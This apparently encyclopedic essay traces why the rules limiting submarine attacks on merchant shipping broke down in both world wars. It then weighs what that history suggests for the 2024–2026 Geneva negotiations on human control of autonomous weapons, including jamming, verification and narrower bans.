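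A submarine ban would have had practical advantages. A government would have had to decide to break it, build boats and train crews, whereas a single captain could break the Protocol's rules in an evening. Rivals might also have noticed the construction. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers, did not provide for verification, and Scharre and Lamberth suspect that its signatories relied on watching each other's shipyards. Those limits lasted fourteen years, until Japan let them expire.

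But France and other countries that wanted submarines rejected Britain's proposals for a ban because of the weapon's military value, the factor Scharre and Lamberth rank first. The only ban ever in force, the one on defeated Germany, lasted until 1935. A general ban might well have lasted longer in wartime than the Protocol did, but governments refused to adopt one for much the same reasons that they broke the Protocol.

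### Impossible rules and costly rules

Scharre and Lamberth say the law on submarine warfare was "essentially impossible" to comply with, but they also say governments could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. If that was an option, captains could also have obeyed the law by letting a merchant ship go when they could not protect its crew.

In December 1939, for example, the British submarine HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away, as Legro (1994) recounts in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required when dealing with merchant ships, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law. But the *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so he could lawfully have torpedoed her without surfacing.

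By complying, *Salmon* gave up one valuable target. To comply in 1917, Germany would have had to give up the unrestricted campaign that the navy had promised would end the war. The idea of capacity to comply obscures this difference, because whether forces can obey a rule and still use a weapon effectively depends on what they are trying to achieve. Submarines could easily obey the rules while hunting warships, but seldom while trying to cut off an enemy's trade.

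Better wording or equipment might rescue a rule that forces are physically unable to follow. Neither helps much when a government understands the rule, could follow it, and expects to lose the war by doing so. Such a government has to fear something even worse from breaking the rule, as Germany feared American entry into the war in 1915 and 1916. Reciprocity could not deter Germany in 1939 because, as Legro notes, the British surface fleet had cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas at the start of the war. Britain therefore had few German merchant ships left to sink in reply.

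A rule confining submarines to attacking warships would have removed the dangerous task of stopping and searching ships. Captains would still have had to identify targets through a periscope, which led to serious mistakes in the attacks on the *Sussex* and the *Athenia*. Governments would also have had to decide whether troopships and armed freighters counted as warships. "Warships only" is similar to a rule Schelling considered for gas, allowing its use only on military personnel, which he thought would be harder to agree on than "no gas". The rule would have been simpler than the Protocol but at least as harmful to a country that needed to attack trade.

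### Legro's rival explanation

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, argues that military culture, meaning armed services' beliefs about the right way to fight, decided which restraints survived. A service whose doctrine favours a forbidden method is more likely to use it by accident and to treat an enemy's accident as a provocation, whereas a service that dislikes the method will accept flimsy explanations and keep incidents quiet.

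Legro tests this on Britain and Germany in three kinds of warfare that both governments wanted to limit in 1939. German submariners had trained for an offensive against trade and received instructions on the prize rules only on the eve of war, so he is not surprised that U-30 sank the *Athenia*. Her attacker claimed that she was zigzagging without lights, but both claims were false. The evening was clear, and the submarine came close enough for its crew to see that she had lifeboats and no guns. The Royal Navy thought in terms of battleships and did not train its submarines to attack commerce. A week later, in its own first submarine accident of the war, it torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*.

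Britain and Germany reacted differently to similar air raids. British bombers struck Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and Germany, whose Luftwaffe saw its main job as supporting the army, did not retaliate. In August twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, causing light damage and four deaths. Churchill responded by sending about a hundred aircraft towards Berlin. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the escalation that followed to accident, miscalculation and emotion. Legro points out that Churchill had asked in July about bombing Berlin, and that the Royal Air Force had spent two decades preparing to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland.

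The gas cases cast doubt on the idea that a clear line is enough to make a restriction hold. When Polish forces used mustard gas against German troops in 1939, German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. When a German air raid on Bari in 1943 released mustard gas from an American supply ship, the Allies censored the medical reports. Both incidents broke the "no gas" rule, and the armies chose to overlook them. Fear of retaliation is part of the reason. In 1942 the British army ignored evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China because it thought India vulnerable. But the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, which Legro takes as a sign that they simply did not want a gas war.

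Legro compares military culture with three other explanations: the confusion of battle, the pressure to strike before the enemy does, and a preference for escalation shared by all armed forces. By his own scoring, culture correctly predicts all seven of his outcomes, and none of the others predicts more than three. But he chose the cases and interpreted the cultures himself, and a broad description of a service's beliefs can be made to fit what the service later did.

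Legro's cultural explanation fits the American navy less well. He notes that it neglected submarines between the wars, despite their obvious use against Japan, yet its admirals planned unrestricted submarine warfare for months and ordered it on the first day of the war. The Royal Navy also gave up its restraint in the spring of 1940, about half a year after Germany. Culture seems to explain the early accidents and the timing quite well, but military value better explains why every navy with an important enemy trade to attack eventually attacked it. Legro's evidence still adds one point to Scharre and Lamberth's list, that a restriction is more likely to hold if forces have trained to follow it before the war.

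### Maas on law and new technology

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), Maas warns that other military uses of AI could bypass a regime built narrowly around human control of autonomous weapons. This concerns him more than whether a rule survives a particular war. He distinguishes two ways AI can bypass a regime. In direct disruption, a new capability does not fit the categories of existing law. In indirect disruption, it may fit them well enough but changes the risks, or the incentives or values of the states involved.

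*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, by Liu, Maas and colleagues, sets out three ways new technology can affect the law. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains how Maas uses them. In legal development, new technology exposes gaps and the law changes to fill them. In displacement, machines automate or replace established legal practices. In destruction, existing regimes decay. Maas's *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019) describes two routes to destruction, here called legal erosion. AI may create legal problems that are hard to fix, and its strategic advantages may give powerful states less reason to take part in a regime or comply with it.

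The following application of these categories to submarines is this reference's own. Direct disruption fits less well than one might expect. Lawyers easily classified the submarine as a warship, and the Protocol did so in its first paragraph. The submarine broke down the category of merchant ship instead, and did so indirectly, through the measures Britain took against it.

Indirect disruption fits the submarine case much better. Submarines let a country without command of the surface attack its enemy's trade, so the old bargain over merchant ships now put that country at a much greater disadvantage. Values may also have shifted, if Holwitt is right that Germany's conduct made unrestricted warfare seem more permissible to American admirals.

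Submarine warfare mostly eroded the law, with some late development and no obvious case of displacement. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 did not adapt the old law, and the San Remo experts clarified it only in 1994. The 1936 Protocol shows that a regime can lose most of its effect and still keep its legal status.

Technological change explains the second collapse less well than the first. The rules governments applied in 1914 predated the submarine, but when governments adopted them again in 1936, they knew what submarines had done. Apart from radio, the main difficulty was already twenty years old. The naval powers knew the law was out of date but could not agree on a change, because any rule easier for submarines to follow would have hurt countries that depended on merchant shipping.

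In 2019, Maas proposed designing regimes that can cope with later innovation. He weighed three approaches but did not claim to have a definitive blueprint. He is more hopeful in his work on nuclear weapons. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), he argues that norms built into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The submarine rules had no inspectorate or standing body behind them. It is doubtful that one would have restrained Germany in 1917, since its leaders knew the rules well.

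Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, grew out of his doctoral dissertation and places these ideas in a wider theory. It treats disruption of the law as one of three kinds of change, alongside changes in how people use AI and in the network of international institutions. It also extends the three outcomes of development, displacement and destruction from law to governance more broadly. According to Rayón-Viña, Maas attributes destruction partly to political interests and conceptual disputes that stop the law adapting, an explanation that fits the submarine negotiations fairly well. Maas also considers how AI could be used to attack institutions, for example by undermining trust in elections.

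Rayón-Viña criticises the book for saying too little about why those who benefit from fast or opaque technological change would accept limits on themselves. This was the difficulty with limiting submarine warfare. Scharre and Lamberth address it better because they begin with what a state would give up.

Scharre asks which restrictions can survive a war, while Maas asks how a regime holds up as technology changes. Their advice can conflict. Scharre and Lamberth want a line simple enough for enemies to follow without communicating, and for new technologies they recommend defining it by a weapon's intended effect, not by technical details that may change. Maas wants arrangements that can adapt, but this requires states to keep agreeing on what the rules mean, which enemies at war are unlikely to do. The London Protocol met neither standard, because it was too complicated to serve as a focal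 point and its signatories had no procedure for updating it.

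## Does the comparison fit human control of AI weapons?

A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost the concealment that made it useful. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that has to wait for a person to approve each attack may lose its speed, or fail altogether when the enemy jams its radio link. Navies abandoned the submarine rules once they expected to gain enough by doing so, and the argument is that armies will probably abandon a requirement for human control for the same reason.

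How far the submarine lesson holds for AI weapons depends on how closely the two cases match and on what a human control requirement would make armed forces do.

### Matching the parts

The operator's approval corresponds to the submarine's warning, since both delay an attack for the sake of people it might harm. But the warning gave those people time to reach the lifeboats. An operator's approval helps them only if the operator notices a mistake, and an operator with only a few seconds to look at a poor image may approve whatever the software proposes. A government could therefore keep the approval step and lose most of its benefit. Maas raises a similar concern, that other uses of AI could bypass rules on human control.

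Keeping a drone's radio link open corresponds to surfacing in a submarine. A captain who surfaced risked his boat and everyone aboard, while a drone operator who loses the link usually loses only the drone, though the enemy may also trace the operator's signals. Operators therefore have less personal reason than captains had to break the rule, but their commanders still want the target destroyed.

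Jamming is like arming merchant ships in that both are defences that make the rule harder to follow. Unlike arming ships, though, jamming does not weaken anyone's legal protection.

The prize rules protected the crews and passengers of merchant ships, which navies badly wanted to sink. A rule requiring human approval of each attack would also cover attacks on tanks and radars, which an army may lawfully destroy. A neutral country is unlikely to threaten war because a drone hit a tank without approval. The kind of outrage that restrained Germany in 1915 and 1916 would come only after an autonomous weapon had killed people who were not lawful targets.

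Reciprocity may not help much either. Two armies fighting with drones could answer a violation in kind, which Britain could not do in 1939. But if both expect to gain from autonomy, the threat of retaliation will not deter them the way it deterred the use of gas.

### What jamming does to the rule

Suppose, for illustration, that a remotely piloted drone loses its link on 60 per cent of sorties and fails, and hits its target on 80 per cent of the rest. It then succeeds on 32 per cent of all sorties. Suppose also that a drone that always finishes the attack alone succeeds on 50 per cent. An army could also combine the two, leaving the operator in charge while the link lasts and letting the drone finish alone only if the link fails.

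| Sorties that lose the link | Operator must finish every attack | Drone always finishes alone | Drone finishes only if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 50% | 74% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 60% | 32% | 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 16% | 50% | 56% |

Below a jamming rate of 37.5 per cent, an army would do worse if it replaced its operators entirely. Above that rate, the number of piloted drones needed for each hit rises quickly. At 80 per cent it is about six, compared with two autonomous drones. The combined method does better than piloted drones at any level of jamming, but only slightly better at low levels. An army would therefore probably start by making an exception to human control for drones that lose their link, and rely on that exception more as jamming got worse.

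The table includes only successful attacks. At 60 per cent jamming, the combined method adds 30 hits for every 100 sorties. If one in twenty of the drones that finished their attacks alone struck a civilian vehicle, the method would also add three such strikes. A government fighting for its survival might accept those strikes in exchange for the extra hits.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the pressure is real. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. Jamming was only one cause. The following month, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent,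 a larger gain than in the example.

With this kind of terminal guidance, the pilot typically still picks the target, and software keeps the drone on it if the link fails. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which avoids jamming and keeps the pilot in control throughout the attack. The cable limits the drones' range and can snag, but submarine captains in 1917 had no comparable way to follow the rules and avoid the danger.

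Reports from 2026 indicate that some weapons now go further. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) referred to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, though armies have not deployed them widely. No treaty requires a person to approve each attack, so these reports don't show an army breaking such a rule, but an army that obeyed one would have to give up letting these weapons strike independently.

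### Control without a radio link

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose land-mine protocol many armies ignored. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. Their December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

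An army can do most of this before launch. A commander might send a drone to look for tanks along ten kilometres of road for half an hour and then shut itself down. Jamming would not stop the drone from keeping to those limits. The nearest equivalent for submarines would have been a rule confining them to certain waters or to attacks on warships.

At the experts' final session, Ireland proposed a rule closer to the old duty to surface, requiring people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records Singapore's reply that this was impossible in practice. Air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can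 call off the attack.

Norway did not think the Irish wording required constant control. It thought that if the law requires a new judgement when circumstances change, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon. But if the situation changed after launch, nobody could do that with a drone whose link was jammed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said at the same session that those laws require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

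Forces can therefore carry out most of the measures in combat, whereas submarines attacking trade often could not do what the London Protocol required. The weakness of the measures is that they are vague. The ICRC acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or operating time. Sri Lanka warned that armies could cite the circumstances of an operation to lower the standard of control. Pakistan objected to wording under which a state might satisfy the rule just by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon then did. Israel and Australia wanted the measures to be options that depended on the situation.

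A rule can be easy to follow because it requires very little. "Context-appropriate" control is no better a focal point than the Protocol's "place of safety", and the Protocol at least specified the conditions that mattered.

Ukraine's position is informative because its forces face so much jamming. Its delegate supported keeping the list of measures and opposed removing the text that explained control, arguing that some states could exploit the gap. Ukraine has diplomatic reasons to support the laws of war, but its delegate evidently did not think these measures would cripple its drones.

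### Whether an enemy could see a violation

When a submarine sank a ship without warning, survivors could usually report it. A drone strike looks much the same whether a pilot guided the drone to the end or software took over. Wreckage may contain a processor capable of choosing targets, but investigators would also need to know which software was running and what instructions the operator had given it. An army could change either between sorties.

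Just before the experts adopted their report, the chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that their definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Inspectors could at least examine a capability. But he also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel had picked, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A drone that can only home in on a tank its pilot has selected apparently falls outside the definition, while one that can search for any tank falls inside it. The two might differ only in their software, which would make inspection harder.

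Limits on area and duration may be easier to check. If weapons repeatedly attack far outside any plausible battle area, or hours after launch, the other side can notice the pattern without reading their code, though a single strike would seldom prove much.

### Narrower bans

A narrow ban might hold better than a general duty of human control. In *Army of None*, Scharre discussed banning only autonomous weapons that target people. The alternatives he discussed were banning all autonomous weapons, agreeing on rules of the road for them, and adopting a general principle about human judgement in war. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed treaty language for the narrower ban, which would prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person.

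The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, such as attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police would use them and that armed groups would acquire them. In December, after governments had again put off a decision on binding rules, the ICRC's blog discussed the proposal again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

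For other targets, the working paper would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and then return to civilian use, and a weapon may not detect the change, a problem that seldom arises with a tank. The restriction would also fit much of what armies already do. Sari (2026) notes that they have mainly used autonomous weapons against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. But Sari expects machine learning to extend these weapons to more kinds of targets and surroundings, so armies may have to give up more uses to keep the restriction.

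"No autonomous weapons against people" is a much better focal point than "appropriate human control", but it is less clear that armies would give up little by accepting it. Drone pilots in Ukraine hunt individual soldiers as well as vehicles, and jamming interferes with both kinds of attack. An army short of pilots could gain a good deal from drones that found infantry without human help, so the comparison with blinding lasers, which armies could give up with little military loss, only partly holds. Armies would lose less if the ban allowed a drone to finish an attack on a soldier its pilot had already picked, but the ban would then not protect a soldier who tried to surrender after the link failed.

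### A more favourable reading of the history

Supporters of regulation can also use the submarine history, to argue that a law may be worth having even if it eventually breaks down. The prize rules restrained German submarines for much of the time before February 1917, which saved people from drowning. The rules also gave the United States a clear standard to invoke against Germany, and later gave the Nuremberg judges one to apply to Dönitz, though they did not base his sentence on it.

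This restraint depended on American pressure. A human control requirement would need similar pressure from an outside country, but the United States is now among the countries resisting binding rules.

Naval mines may offer a better precedent. Ukraine's delegate told the experts that the proposed measures had parallels going back to the Hague agreements of 1907. One of those agreements required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their crew's control, and anchored ones to become harmless if they broke loose. These limits applied to weapons that struck without further human action, and engineers could build the safeguards in before anyone came under fire. Even so, both sides mined large parts of the North Sea in the First World War, which suggests that technical safeguards do little to limit how widely a navy uses a weapon.

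### An uncrewed submarine under the 1936 rules

The London Protocol is still in force, so a navy that sent an uncrewed submarine against merchant ships would have to decide how to comply with it. A lawyer might argue that the Protocol does not cover such a submarine, because the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a naval crew. But the law of naval war traditionally lets only warships capture or sink merchant ships, so this argument could leave the navy with no right to attack them.

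If the Protocol does apply, an uncrewed submarine could meet the first step more easily than U-17 did. It could surface and order a ship to stop by radio, risking an expensive machine but no lives. The search would be harder because the submarine would have nobody to send across, so it would have to rely on documents and tracking data that the merchant ship could falsify.

An uncrewed submarine would have no room for the ship's passengers and crew, and lifeboats alone in mid-ocean would not be a place of safety. There the submarine would have to hold the ship until a crewed vessel arrived to take people off, or let it go. Removing the submarine's crew takes away Germany's best excuse for attacking without warning, but does not solve the problem of rescue.

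A human control requirement would recreate almost exactly the original dilemma between obeying the rule and staying hidden. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged boat would have to come near the surface or raise an antenna to ask for approval, and might reveal its position. A navy could avoid this by setting the boat to attack only warships in a defined area. That would satisfy the ICRC's proposed restriction and, if the boat could tell warships from merchant ships, would prevent attacks on merchant shipping.

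### The negotiations in Geneva

According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch says the final text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. It no longer mentions ethical considerations or requires that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

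On 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement.

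The United States accepts that some measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of a weapon's expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate wanted the rules to require the ability to redirect or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible", and proposed similar wording for deactivation, borrowed from the convention's amended land-mine protocol. This would meet the objection that a rule might demand the impossible, but it would let armies decide for themselves when control was feasible.

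Russia went further in September. Its delegate called human control important but rejected any new restrictions and left the form of control to each state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. An enemy could hardly tell when a state had broken such a rule.

China said at the experts' session that human control should be a core element of the text. But it objected to listing limits on duration and area and wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets. It also worried that a ban on weapons changing their own missions might amount to requiring constant human control. At the preparatory meeting, it supported further developing rules within the convention.

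Germany accepted the Protocol when it had few submarines to restrict. Today's military powers are already building the weapons under negotiation, and they are arguing over individual words. Their resistance makes a strong treaty less likely, but if they did accept a rule, their acceptance might be better evidence of how they intended to fight than Germany's was.
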